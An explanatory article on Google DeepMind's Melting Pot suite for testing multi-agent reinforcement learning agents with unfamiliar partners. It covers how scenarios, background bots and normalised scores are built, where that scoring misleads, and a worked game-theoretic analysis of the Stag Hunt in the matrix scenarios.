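# Melting Pot games for measuring cooperation: stag hunt, coordination and cooperative mining

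## What Melting Pot is and the games it draws on

Melting Pot is an open-source collection of multi-player games for testing how well artificial agents cope with partners they have never met. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, released it in July 2021 and a much larger second version in November 2022. The games are small two-dimensional worlds in which agents gather objects, harvest apples, mine ore and fire beams at one another, and in most of them the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Agents first learn a game by playing it with other learning agents. They then play it with strangers, without learning any further, and researchers use the scores from this second stage to compare learning methods.

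The agents learn by reinforcement learning. Each agent tries actions in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Nobody shows it the right move. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each next action, depending on what the agent has seen and done so far. When several agents learn in one world, each agent's policy is part of the others' environment.

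### Why the test needs strangers

A group that learns together can settle into habits that work only inside the group. If every agent in a simulated town learns to dodge oncoming traffic by moving left, the agents will never collide with one another, but any of them may collide with a newcomer who moves right. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built the first version of the suite to test how well agents perform with new co-players. They pointed out that no existing suite of multi-agent games made this its main test. In their trials of the suite's stag hunt game, some agents that did well with their training companions dropped towards the level of random play with new ones.

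Their leading example is a maker of self-driving cars. The firm cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival fleets or will sell so well that they become the majority, so the cars have to behave sensibly in either case. Leibo and colleagues concluded that agents should do well across many kinds of social situation, deal effectively with individuals they did not meet in training, and pass the test of "what if everyone behaved like that?" The project's current page, Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, now lists only the first two demands.

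In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) added a broader motive. They consider research on AI capabilities too "solipsistic" because it measures the perception or planning of a single agent and leaves the social consequences for other researchers to deal with afterwards. They also hold that humans differ from other mammals mainly in social skills such as negotiation, imitation and keeping promises, so anyone who wants human-like AI has to build these in. This second claim is open to dispute, but the suite does not really depend on it, because the risk that agents merely adapt to each other's quirks is reason enough to test them with strangers.

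### Substrate, background population, scenario

Building a fresh test for a game-playing agent is normally slow work, close to designing a new computer game. Leibo and colleagues saw that multi-player games offer a way round this, because a change of co-players changes the task even if the world stays exactly as it was. One game can therefore supply many tests. They wrote the recipe as an equation:

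**substrate + background population = scenario**

The substrate is the game world without its players: the map, objects, rules and rewards. The background population is a set of bots that the developers train beforehand and keep away from the agents under test until the test itself. A scenario puts some of these bots into a substrate and leaves a fixed number of places for the agents under test, called the focal population. The main score is the average reward per focal agent, excluding the bots' rewards.

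Focal agents are allowed to train in the substrate without limit, so by the time of the test they know the map and the rules, and only the other players are new. A low score should therefore indicate trouble with unfamiliar partners, but only if the agents had learned the game in training. They had not always done so. In the cooking games of the 2021 release, no agent beat random play, even with the partners it had trained with.

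A scenario is in resident mode when focal agents outnumber the bots. It usually tests whether the cooperation a population has developed on its own survives a few outsiders. In visitor mode the bots are the majority, and the scenario often tests whether a newcomer can notice how the others behave and fit in. One of the eight-player coordination games, for example, has some scenarios with seven focal agents and one bot, and others with one focal agent and seven bots. A two-player game with one focal agent and one bot is in neither mode. The name Melting Pot comes from this mixing, which Agapiou and colleagues compare to immigrants from many cultures arriving in one place.

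The test also draws each focal agent independently from the trained population, so designers cannot enter a fixed team in which one member always cleans and another always harvests. Agents can still divide the labour, but they have to work out who does what during play. The first version included a "universalization" test that filled every place with copies of a single policy. It exposed populations whose members had each learned a narrow job and relied on others to do the rest.

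### Size, versions and upkeep

When Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues announced *Melting Pot* (2021), it had 21 substrates and over 85 scenarios. The games took two to sixteen players, and most took around eight. Leibo and colleagues left out turn-based games and games of language and communication, so players have to show their intentions through their actions. Version 2.0 has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, and it allows players in the same game to have different roles, such as predator and prey.

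For the second version, the developers replaced every substrate, bot and scenario of version 1 with new versions, according to Google DeepMind's *Releases* page. Scores from 2021 and 2023 are therefore not directly comparable, even if the game has kept its name. Version 2.3.0, in June 2024, added the scenarios from a contest at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine learning conference. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues have written up the contest. Two of the added scenarios had faults, and version 2.4.0 fixed one and deleted the other in December 2024.

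Version 2.4.0 was still the newest in April 2026. Google DeepMind says it plans to maintain and extend the suite, but also notes that Melting Pot is not an officially supported Google product. The *dm-meltingpot* record on Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source packages, covers activity up to the summer of 2025. The repository was open and had received a code change on 1 August, but automated programs had submitted 43 of the 44 changes proposed in the past year. This looks like routine upkeep of a finished tool, with little sign of new games.

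Other researchers have continued to build on Melting Pot, partly because the original takes so much computing power to run. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote that training needs over 1,000 processors and complained that the code for the suite's baseline algorithms was not public. They rewrote nine games, mostly from version 2.0, so that training runs at least 50 times faster. However, the maps differ from the originals and the agents receive a grid of numbers instead of an image, so scores from the two suites are not comparable.

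Two works from October 2026 still use the games. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden rules to two of the games to test language models. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) trained agents on a smaller version of the mining game's map because the full one exhausted the graphics card's memory, but ran the final test on the original map against the official bots.

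### What an agent sees and does

An agent sees only the part of the world around it. In most substrates its view is a window of 11 by 11 cells, which covers nine rows in front of the agent, one row behind it and five columns to either side. Each cell is 8 by 8 pixels, so the full view is a colour image of 88 by 88 pixels. A few substrates have smaller windows. In the developers' own trials, the learning agents worked from these pixels, so they had to learn that a yellow patch was gold ore or that a moving figure was another player.

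Players can step forward, backward, left or right, and turn left or right. Most of the games discussed below add a beam whose effect depends on the game. In the mining game, it extracts ore. In Clean Up, where a dirty river stops apples from growing, players have one beam that removes pollution and another that zaps other players. In the games with "in the matrix" in their titles, the beam starts an encounter between two players, and the objects each has collected determine what both earn.

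Every substrate is a partially observable Markov game. At each step, each player sees part of the world's state, and all players choose an action at the same time. The world then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, everybody's actions and possibly chance, and each player receives its own reward. These rewards need not add up to zero, so all players can gain together or lose together. The agents aren't told the rules, so they have to learn by trial and error what earns reward, while also working out what the other players are doing.

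### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Melting Pot's games draw on much simpler games from game theory. A payoff table describes a game in which two players each make one choice. The rows are the first player's options, the columns are the second player's, and each cell lists both players' payoffs for that pair of choices. A best response is the option that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

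An equilibrium is stable in this limited sense, but both players may earn less in it than they would in some other cell of the table. A game may also have several equilibria, and then the theory alone does not determine where the players will end up.

Agapiou and colleagues describe two ways to earn a high reward in the "in the matrix" games. An agent can gather the objects that correspond to an equilibrium strategy, or it can work out what its partner is gathering and prepare the best response. The second way deserves more attention in a Melting Pot test because the developers fix the bots' policies beforehand, and some bots follow rules that are far from optimal. An agent that relies on the equilibrium and ignores its actual partner may well earn less than it could.

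### Temptation, fear and arbitrary choice

Players can fail to cooperate for different reasons, and the classic games separate them. In the prisoner's dilemma, players are tempted to defect because each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both would earn more if both cooperated.

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. Cooperation is the best response to a partner who cooperates. But a player may hunt hare for fear that the partner will not come, since a lone stag hunter gives up a safe hare for nothing. Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both equilibria, and the first is better for everyone.

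In a pure coordination problem, several ways of acting work equally well as long as everyone picks the same one, as with driving on the left or on the right. There is no temptation to defect and no safer option to fall back on. The group's choice is a convention, and it works for each person only because the others follow it too. A stranger with a different convention can therefore fail without being selfish.

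The term "social dilemma" covers the first of these cases and, for some writers, the second. In the narrow sense, each player gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. Guo, Fang and colleagues follow a wider definition from earlier work on games that unfold over many steps. It requires that mutual cooperation pays better than mutual defection, and also better than cooperating while everyone else defects. Defectors must also out-earn cooperators when few players cooperate ("fear"), when many do ("greed"), or both. A stag hunt meets this definition through fear alone. The narrow sense is more useful for reading Melting Pot scores because it separates stag hunts from prisoner's dilemmas. Assurance that a partner will cooperate removes the fear of being left alone in a stag hunt, but not the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

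In the Stag Hunt in the matrix substrate, agents may avoid cooperating because they fear their partner won't join them. Coop Mining offers a similar choice between safe iron and shared gold, but the partner must first be nearby. In Pure Coordination, Rationalizable Coordination, and Bach or Stravinsky, agents can fail to find a convention or to adopt someone else's. In Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Clean Up and Commons Harvest, agents are tempted to profit from the restraint or effort of others. The substrates don't fully separate these problems, since an agent can also score badly in any of them just because it never learned to find its way around the map.

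## How the test partners are made and how agents are scored

Melting Pot gives one main score per scenario, usually from 0 to 1. The score depends on how the agents play, but also on the partner bots the developers built and the reference agents that set the two ends of the scale. Some scores look good only because one of those reference agents did badly.

### An evaluation from start to finish

Researchers first train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like, using any method that doesn't involve the test scenarios. During training, they may give an agent information it won't have in the test, such as what the other players see and earn. They don't know which bots their agents will meet or how many of the players will be their own agents. For the version 2.0 trials, Agapiou and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps and repeated the training three times per substrate.

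The researchers then submit a population, usually the set of policies that trained together. If a game has different roles, the population has a separate pool for each role. Policies don't transfer between games, because what an agent sees and can do differs in each one. The researchers therefore run their training method separately on each game.

Next, the test fills the player slots. A short entry in each scenario's code states how many slots go to focal agents, how many go to bots, and which set of bots to draw from. Google DeepMind's guide to extending the suite gives an example with four focal agents and three bots. The test draws focal agents with replacement, so one policy may fill several slots. With seven policies and four slots, about 65% of episodes would contain at least one duplicate. In the developers' training runs, each agent took at most one slot per episode, so an agent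 may meet a copy of itself for the first time in the test.

The episode then runs with learning switched off. An agent with a memory, like those in the developers' trials, can still change its behaviour after watching a partner for a while, but only if it learned to do so in training.

The result of one episode depends partly on which players are drawn and on chance events in the game, so researchers average over many episodes. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 contest used 4 episodes while teams were developing their entries, 20 in a practice round and 80 in the final. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds that eight weaker submissions had only 20 in the final, so their results are less precise.

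The contest then averaged the scenario scores within each substrate and averaged those results across the four substrates. According to AIcrowd (2023), which hosted the contest, the organisers did this because the substrates have different numbers of scenarios. A plain average over all scenarios would have given more weight to substrates with more scenarios.

### The formula for the main score

The developers call the main score the focal per-capita return. Leibo and colleagues define it like this, with the sum running over all players from i = 1 to N:

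**R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) × Σ cᵢ E[Rᵢ(π | M)]**

- M is the substrate, and N is the number of players in it.
- c is a list with one entry per player. The entry cᵢ is 1 if player i is a focal agent and 0 if it is a bot.
- m is the number of focal agents, which is also the number of ones in c.
- f is the focal population and g is the background population.
- π is the group of policies playing together. Player i's policy comes from f if cᵢ is 1, and from g if cᵢ is 0.
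- Rᵢ is the total reward of player i over an episode, and E means the average over the random draws of policies.

Multiplying by cᵢ removes the bots' rewards from the sum, and dividing by m gives the average for the focal agents. Suppose three focal agents earn 120, 60 and 30 in a seven-player game, while the four bots earn 10 each. The focal per-capita return is (120 + 60 + 30) / 3 = 70. It would still be 70 if the focal agents had earned 70 each, or if the bots had earned nothing.

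### How the developers make a bot

Designers start with a description of how a bot should behave, such as "mostly hunts hare" or "never zaps anyone", and then need a reward that will teach it to do so. Every substrate sends out signals, called events, when players interact with each other or with the world, such as when one player zaps another or someone eats an apple. Designers can attach rewards to these events and restrict them to particular players or places. To train pacifists for an apple-harvesting game, they gave a bot a negative reward each time it fired the zapping beam. Training a bot this way is much easier than training a focal agent, which can learn only from the pixels on its screen and the game's own rewards.

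The developers also used simpler methods to make some bots. In a berry-planting game, they trained a wider set of bots and kept those that tended to plant green berries. To get a mediocre bot for a cooking game, they used a version of a skilled bot from earlier in its training.

A harder case was a game in which two players must share a room of apples and each guard one of its two entrances. Leibo and colleagues wanted trustworthy partners for this test, but knew that current agents rarely learn such trust. So they fined the bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The bots stopped crossing it, and each guarded one entrance and picked apples only on its own side. A focal agent that relies on such a bot will do well, although the bot has only learned to avoid certain tiles. The bots in Melting Pot behave cooperatively or selfishly, but it would be a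 mistake to infer motives from their behaviour.

Some behaviour is too conditional for a single reward. In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, the developers wanted a bot that cleans only when others clean. A reward for cleaning would produce a bot that always cleans. They used a method they call "puppet", which works in two stages:

1. They train one neural network to follow several goals, such as cleaning or eating. The network receives the current goal as an extra input. During training the goal switches at random intervals, and the network earns reward for pursuing whichever goal is active.
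2. They write a short Python script that sets the goal during play. If at least two other players are cleaning, the goal is to clean. Otherwise it is to eat.

The network has learned how to reach the river and aim the cleaning beam, but hand-written code determines when it does so. This code uses game events, so it may respond to cleaning outside the bot's field of view.

Variants are easy to make. A "suspicious" version waits until three others are cleaning before it joins in, and a "nice" version cleans for at least the first 200 steps whatever anyone else does. The thresholds also changed between releases. In 2021 the ordinary bot joined in when one other player cleaned, but in version 2.0 it needs two, so a single reliable cleaner in the focal group is no longer enough to get its help.

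Finally, the developers check each candidate by running 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, some that trained with it and some that did not. They reject any bot that fails to do what they trained it for. This check can't cover the agents that other researchers will submit years later, so the developers prepare for them by training some bots with different kinds of partners. In the rock-paper-scissors game, for example, specialists in one move trained alongside "free" bots that learned from the game's real rewards, much as a focal agent would. A bot could still behave oddly with a partner unlike any it has met, and then a scenario might not test what it is described as testing. Trivedi and colleagues made the contest's bots by the same process.

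### From raw reward to a score between 0 and 1

Raw returns are hard to compare across games. In the 2021 trials they ran into the hundreds in Clean Up, but no agent reached 5 in Pure Coordination. The developers therefore rescale them:

**normalised score = (return − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)**

The low reference score usually comes from an agent that picks every action at random. The high one usually comes from an exploiter, an agent that trains only to maximise its own reward, directly on the test scenario and with the same bots it will be scored against. Ordinary entrants aren't allowed to train this way, so the exploiter's score should give a rough idea of what is possible.

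In an invented scenario where the random agent earns 5 and the exploiter earns 45, an agent that earns 25 scores (25 − 5) / (45 − 5) = 0.5. Leibo et al. and Agapiou et al. both set the scale by the worst and best agents in the comparison. If another agent joins and earns 55, 55 becomes the top of the scale, and the first agent's score drops to (25 − 5) / (55 − 5) = 0.4 even though it still earns 25.

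The contest avoided this by fixing the scale in advance. In each scenario, the worst baseline result from version 2.0 counted as 0 and the best as 1, and entries could score outside that range. In the invented scenario, the newcomer would score 1.25, and an entry that earned 1 would score −0.1. A contest score above 1 means that the entry beat the best earlier result, but its agents may not have cooperated fully, or at all.

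### When the reference agents fail

In 16 scenarios of version 2.0, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. Five were in two-player rock-paper-scissors, where Agapiou and colleagues trained a replacement exploiter with another algorithm and got strong results. The other eleven include scenarios from Clean Up, Commons Harvest, the cooking games and a team paintball game. Agapiou and colleagues warn that ordinary agents' scores look artificially high in such cases.

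One reason exploiters can do badly is that they are selfish. In one Clean Up scenario, four focal agents share the river with three bots that never clean. If all four focal agents are exploiters that care only about their own apples, nobody cleans and no apples grow. The raw figures from 2021 are consistent with this: the exploiters earned 0.0, while the best agents, which had trained on the group's average reward, earned 28.4. Under the developers' rule, 28.4 became the top of the scale, a score of 1. The exploiters were supposed to show what a good result looks like, and because they failed to, the score doesn't show whether 28.4 is close to the best possible result or far below it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards within their group would set a better upper limit in games like this.

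Reward sharing would not help against bots that are too strong. In one scenario of the 2021 team game King of the Hill, the exploiter and the random agent both scored −990.4, while the best ordinary agents scored −3.2. An exploiter faces expert opponents from the start of training, so it hardly ever wins and has little success to learn from. Agents that train against each other face opponents at their own level, which improve along with them.

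The random agent can be misleading too. In some of the cooking games in version 2.0, it beat every other agent when paired with skilled bots, because it mostly stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered. In the 2021 results for one kitchen, the exploiter earned 268.0, the random agent 247.8 and the worst trained agent 161.5. On a scale where the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1, the random agent would score about 0.81. Three bots were cooking in that scenario, and they evidently accounted for most of its score.

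### Coins: a good score without cooperation

Normalisation fails most clearly in Coins, a two-player game. Coins appear at random places in a room, each equally likely to be either player's colour. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone, and defecting means taking coins of either colour.

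Some simple arithmetic shows why this resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten coins appear, five of each colour, and two equally quick players split any colour that both of them collect. The payoffs, with the focal agent's first, would be:

| | Partner takes only its own colour | Partner takes every coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Focal agent takes only its own colour** | 5, 5 | −2.5, 7.5 |
| **Focal agent takes every coin** | 7.5, −2.5 | 0, 0 |

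Taking every coin earns a player more points whatever the partner does, but if both players do this, each scores zero. In the bottom right cell, each player gains five points by picking up five coins and loses five because the partner takes two and a half coins of the player's colour, at 2 points each.

The suite has seven Coins scenarios. In three, the partner always cooperates, always defects, or is one of these two at random, and the focal agent earns most by defecting. In the other four, the partner is a reciprocator, which cooperates until the focal agent takes too many of its coins. A generous reciprocator tolerates two such coins within 150 steps and punishes the third by defecting for the next 150. A harsh one punishes the first. Two of the reciprocators begin their punishment with a period of spite, when they seek out coins of the focal agent's colour even when this lowers their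 own reward. With any reciprocator, the focal agent earns most by cooperating. To do well in all seven scenarios, an agent therefore has to distinguish partners that will retaliate from those that won't.

None of the agents in the version 2.0 trials learned to cooperate, but their normalised scores were high. According to Agapiou and colleagues, the random agent had a large negative return, whereas mutual defection gives a return near zero and mutual cooperation a large positive one. A likely reason is that the random agent collects few coins itself and loses 2 points each time a partner that takes every colour picks up a coin of the agent's colour.

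A made-up example shows how the same behaviour can get different scores when the ends of the scale change. Suppose the random agent earns −200, two defectors earn 0 each and two cooperators earn 100 each. Even if full cooperation marks the top of the scale, agents that always defect score (0 + 200) / (100 + 200), or 0.67. If the exploiter also fails to cooperate and the best return in the comparison is only 10, the same defectors score 200 / 210, or 0.95. If full cooperation marks the top but the random agent earns −20, they score 20 / 120, or 0.17.

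The developers noticed the problem by watching the agents play. Raw returns around zero would have raised the same suspicion, because mutual defection should produce such values in this game. For a social dilemma, the return from mutual defection would be a more useful zero point than random play, because agents could then score above zero only by doing better than mutual defection. Researchers can run the official tests on their own agents with an evaluation library from Google DeepMind, which also publishes the version 2.0 results in a notebook.

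### Why only the focal agents' reward counts

Agapiou and colleagues wanted one clear measure that works across the whole suite and ranks learning methods, so they used the focal return. Although the suite is about social behaviour, they rejected the sum of everybody's rewards because some of the games are zero-sum, and in those the total is always zero however well or badly anyone plays.

This is a good argument for using one measure across all the games, but a weaker argument for using that measure to judge cooperation in a particular game. Most of the games are not zero-sum. In those, the total reward varies with how the agents play, so researchers can report it.

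However, ranking agents by total return would reward them for letting others exploit them. In the Coins table, when the partner takes every coin, the total is 0 if the agent defects and 5 if it cooperates, but cooperating lowers the agent's own return. The contest organisers wanted agents that cooperate without being too easy to exploit, and the focal return at least penalises those that are.

The official score leaves out the harm that focal agents do to others. In Coins, a focal agent whose partner always cooperates can raise its own return from 5 to 7.5 by taking every coin. The partner's return falls from 5 to −2.5 and the total is halved, but the score goes up. Agapiou and colleagues say that defection is the best strategy in that scenario. A high average over several scenarios can therefore reflect exploitation as well as cooperation.

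For the contest, Trivedi and colleagues defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which they measured by the summed reward of all players, including bots. But they ranked the teams by focal return. They tried to reconcile the two by using only scenarios in which an agent could serve its own goals and the general welfare at once. Agents didn't have to do both, however, and teams with high focal returns often left the bots with poor ones. Tešić and colleagues later found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no prosocial ability.

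The focal return also does not depend on how the focal agents divide their rewards. In one version of Commons Harvest, a few players can each seize a room full of apples and keep the other players out. Taking turns might produce as many apples and spread them more fairly, but Agapiou and colleagues concede that agents would not score higher for doing so. They add that they have never seen agents learn to take turns there.

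### Measuring harm and unequal shares

To address these gaps, the developers propose two secondary measures from the same test episodes. One is the background per-capita return, the average total reward per bot. It can show when the focal agents cause side effects that affect others but not themselves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that it may also give some idea of how trained agents would affect humans.

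Some bots earn little whichever agents they play with, because the designers built them to clean a river and rarely eat. To tell whether focal agents harm the bots, researchers therefore have to compare what the same bots earn alongside different focal agents.

Their other measure describes how evenly the bots' rewards are spread:

**Q = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|) / (2b × Σᵢ rᵢ)**

Here b is the number of bots and rᵢ is the return of bot i, with negative returns counted as zero. The double sum adds the differences between all pairs of bots, and the fraction is the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. If four bots earn 40 each, Q is 1. If one earns 100 and the others 20 each, the average is still 40 but Q falls to 0.625. When only one bot earns anything, the formula gives 1/b, which is 0.25 for four bots, not 0 as Leibo and colleagues write, so values from groups of different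 sizes aren't quite comparable. Because negative returns count as zero, Q also doesn't distinguish a bot that lost heavily from one that earned nothing.

Leibo and colleagues tried both measures on their 2021 agents. On average, the bots earned more alongside prosocial agents, which learn from the group's average reward instead of their own. The exceptions were the cooking and chemistry games, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task well enough to be useful partners. The prosocial agents did worse overall on the focal return, so the choice of measure affects which training method looks better.

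Prosocial training usually did not reduce equality among the bots. In Chicken, where mutual aggression gives the worst outcome, it greatly raised the bots' average return but made their returns slightly less equal, probably because some bots found a cooperative agent to exploit and others did not.

These results leave out scenarios in which focal agents outnumber the bots, because those scenarios had too few bots for a reliable estimate. So they don't show how a majority of trained agents treats one or two unfamiliar bots. Neither measure covers inequality among the focal agents, as in the apple rooms, although researchers could apply the same formula to the focal agents' returns.

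## Stag Hunt in the matrix: will the partner join a risky hunt?

In Stag Hunt in the matrix, players walk around a small map and pick up green objects, which stand for stag, and red objects, which stand for hare. They then meet in pairs. As in the classic stag hunt, bringing stag earns a reward only if the partner brings it too. The game has a two-player form called Repeated and an eight-player form called Arena.

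### From collected objects to a payoff

Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced the mechanism behind all the "in the matrix" games in *Options as responses*, using two versions of rock-paper-scissors. They designed the games so that playing "rock" takes a long series of actions. A player has to find rocks, avoid picking up paper and scissors, and then confront an opponent. An agent must therefore learn both which strategy to choose and how to carry it out. Melting Pot keeps this design and swaps in other payoff tables.

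Each type of object corresponds to one option in the table. A player's inventory ρ is the count of each type it holds, and every player starts with one of each. The inventory becomes a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities for choosing the options:

**vᵢ = ρᵢ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K)**

Here K is the number of object types. A player with six stag and one hare counts as choosing stag with probability 6/7. The more objects of one type a player collects, the closer it comes to a pure choice, but it never reaches one because it started with an object of the other type.

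In symmetric games such as the stag hunt, the player who fires the interaction beam is the row player and the one it hits is the column player. Their rewards are:

**r_row = v_rowᵀ A_row v_col and r_col = v_rowᵀ A_col v_col**

A_row and A_col are the two players' payoff tables. The formula multiplies each cell of a table by the probability that the two mixed strategies land on it, then adds up the results. There is no random draw, so both players receive exactly the average payoff for their strategies. In a symmetric game, the payoff doesn't depend on who fired. But the timing can matter a lot, because either player can force an encounter before the other has finished collecting.

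Players see their own inventories but not anyone else's. To infer what another player holds, they can watch what that player picks up or, as Vezhnevets and colleagues suggested for the original game, explore the map and notice which objects are missing. *The Matrix* documents an unofficial copy of the two-player prisoner's dilemma game from the same family. Inferring inventories is hard in that copy because a player sees only 5 by 5 cells of a 15 by 23 map, or about 7% of it, at a time. Nobody can start an encounter until both players have collected at least one object, and three beam hits destroy an object on the ground. The stag hunt probably shares these details, but the documentation covers only the prisoner's dilemma.

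After an encounter, both players leave the map and their inventories return to one of each type. According to Agapiou and colleagues, they stay away for 50 steps in Arena games and 5 in Repeated games. An episode lasts at least 1,000 steps and then has a 10% chance of ending after each further 100, so the average is about 2,000. A trained pair in a Repeated game usually has more than 50 encounters per episode. In Arena, a player can choose whom to fire at but can't stop others from firing at it.

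### How sure of the partner does a stag hunter have to be?

The stag hunt uses this table, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Player plays hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose a player thinks its partner will play stag with probability p. Stag then earns 4p on average, because it earns 4 if the partner also plays stag and 0 otherwise. Hare earns 2 in either case. Stag is the better choice if 4p > 2, so the break-even probability is 1/2.

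Economists use two standards to compare the equilibria of such a game. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives both players more than the other does. Here that is both players choosing stag, which earns them 4 each, compared with 2 each if both choose hare. An option is risk dominant if it is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to choose either option. In many stag hunts hare is risk dominant, so the two standards favor different equilibria. In Melting Pot's version, both options earn 2 on average against such a partner, so neither equilibrium is risk dominant.

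Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used the break-even probability to explain where learners end up. Write h for the payoff from hunting together, g for hunting alone, c for playing safe while the partner hunts and m for both playing safe. Setting the average payoffs of the two options equal gives:

**p\* = (m − g) / ((h − c) + (m − g))**

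If each player initially expects the other to hunt with a probability above p\*, both hunt, and seeing the other hunt raises their expectations further. If both start below p\*, the same process leads them to play safe. Stag is risk dominant when p\* is below 1/2. (Peysakhovich and Lerer mistakenly state the reverse in a footnote.) The formula helps compare stag hunts with different payoffs. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), for example, gives a hare hunter 3 if the partner hunts stag and 1 if the partner also hunts hare. The payoffs for stag are again 4 and 0, and p\* is again 1/2.

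The inventories blur these numbers a little. Let x be the share of stag in a player's inventory and y the share in its partner's. With Melting Pot's table, the payoff formula reduces to:

**reward = 2 + 2x(2y − 1)**

If two players have each added five objects of one kind, their inventories are six to one, and the rewards are:

| | Partner added five stag | Partner added five hare |
|---|---|---|
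| **Player added five stag** | 3.22, 3.22 | 0.78, 2.20 |
| **Player added five hare** | 2.20, 0.78 | 1.80, 1.80 |

Hare is no longer perfectly safe, because a hare player still holds the stag it started with. That stag slightly raises its reward when the partner has stag and slightly lowers it when the partner has hare. Collecting more objects brings the rewards closer to the original table, but each extra object adds less. Two stag players earn 2.44 each after adding one object, 2.96 after three, 3.22 after five and 3.38 after seven. Each object takes time to fetch, so at some point it is better to find the partner than to keep collecting.

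A player knows its own mix, so it can also use the formula to work out its partner's mix from the reward. If the partner's inventory is half stag and half hare, the reward is 2 whatever the player has collected. Untrained agents that pick up both colours equally often would therefore give each other no reason to favour stag or hare. Early in training, a small detail such as which objects lie closer to the starting points could tip a group towards either one.

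### What the eighteen scenarios test

Arena has eight scenarios and Repeated has ten. The bots in them mostly follow simple rules, and the best reply depends on which rule the partner follows.

In some scenarios, the bots' choices are fixed, so the agent only needs to match them. In Arena, one focal agent joins seven bots that always play stag, or seven that always play hare. Two Repeated scenarios pair it with one bot, a stag player in one and a hare player in the other. A third Repeated scenario draws the bot at random from both kinds. These bots collect at least five or seven objects before an encounter, so an agent that explores the map has a fair chance of seeing what they are collecting.

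The random draw makes this last scenario a clean test of adaptation. Suppose the two kinds of bot are equally likely and everyone adds five objects. An agent that always plays stag earns 3.22 with one kind and 0.78 with the other. One that always plays hare earns 2.20 and 1.80, and one that arrives with equal numbers of stag and hare objects earns 2.71 and 1.29. All three average 2. An agent can do better only by matching its partner, which would raise its average to 2.51.

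Two Arena scenarios put five focal agents together with three bots that always play stag or always play hare. According to Agapiou and colleagues, these mostly test whether the focal agents cooperate among themselves. With three hare bots and random encounters, a focal agent would do only slightly better by playing stag than hare, even if the other focal agents all played stag. It would meet another focal agent four times in seven. With five objects added to each player's inventory, it would earn an average of 2.17 from stag and 2.03 from hare. The margin grows if the focal agents seek each other out.

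Choosing partners matters even more in the Arena scenario with three focal agents and five bots. Some bots always play stag and some always play hare, so an agent should find out which is which and fire at the stag players. An agent that chooses poorly gets a low reward and also sits out 50 steps.

Five scenarios use grim reciprocators, bots that play stag until they have met a set number of hare players and then play hare for the rest of the episode. In both forms of the game, one scenario has bots that switch after one hare and another has bots that switch after two. The third Arena scenario mixes bots with limits of one, two and three, and has three focal agents. The right choice is always stag. Playing hare against a stag player earns 2.20 instead of 3.22, so unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, there is no temptation to exploit a bot before it retaliates. An agent that sets off a grim reciprocator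 in the stag hunt has been overcautious or clumsy, not greedy.

In Arena, one mistake can also hurt others, because after any partner plays hare against it, a bot plays hare with everyone. Under the rule as Agapiou and colleagues describe it, a bot that has switched could make the next stag-playing bot it meets switch too, and hare could spread through the whole group.

Two Repeated scenarios use tit-for-tat, which means doing whatever the partner did last time. One bot always follows the rule, and the other sometimes plays hare by mistake. These mistakes hurt an agent that also plays strict tit-for-tat. If the bot plays hare once while the agent plays stag, the agent plays hare in the next encounter, but the bot has gone back to stag. The two then keep swapping roles, each earning 0.78 and 2.20 in turn. Each averages 1.49, less than the 1.80 they would get if both played hare every time.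 An agent can avoid this by continuing to play stag after a single hare.

In another scenario the bot plays stag for a while and then changes to hare. Agapiou and colleagues call this a test of flexibility.

In the last two scenarios, the bot starts with hare and switches to tit-for-tat only if the agent punishes it. In one of the two, it also makes occasional errors. But an agent can hardly punish its partner in a stag hunt. In the original table, a hare player earns 2 whatever its partner does, and with five objects added it loses only about 0.4 when the partner switches from stag to hare. The "punishment" that triggers the bot's switch is presumably just the agent's own choice of hare. If so, an agent that always plays stag never triggers it. The agent has to play hare first and then try stag again. The bot will probably answer the first attempt with hare, since it copies the agent's previous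 choice. That round earns the agent about 1.0 less than another round of hare would, but each later round of joint stag earns it about 1.4 more.

The best opening move in these scenarios depends on the partner. An agent that opens with stag against a hare player loses about 1.0 once, while one that opens with hare against a strict grim reciprocator loses about 1.4 in each of the remaining encounters, or roughly 70 over an episode of 50. So a sensible policy for the Repeated game would open with stag, overlook a single hare, switch to hare if the partner keeps playing it, and try stag again occasionally. This policy should do reasonably well in all ten scenarios, but an agent can follow it only if it remembers earlier encounters.

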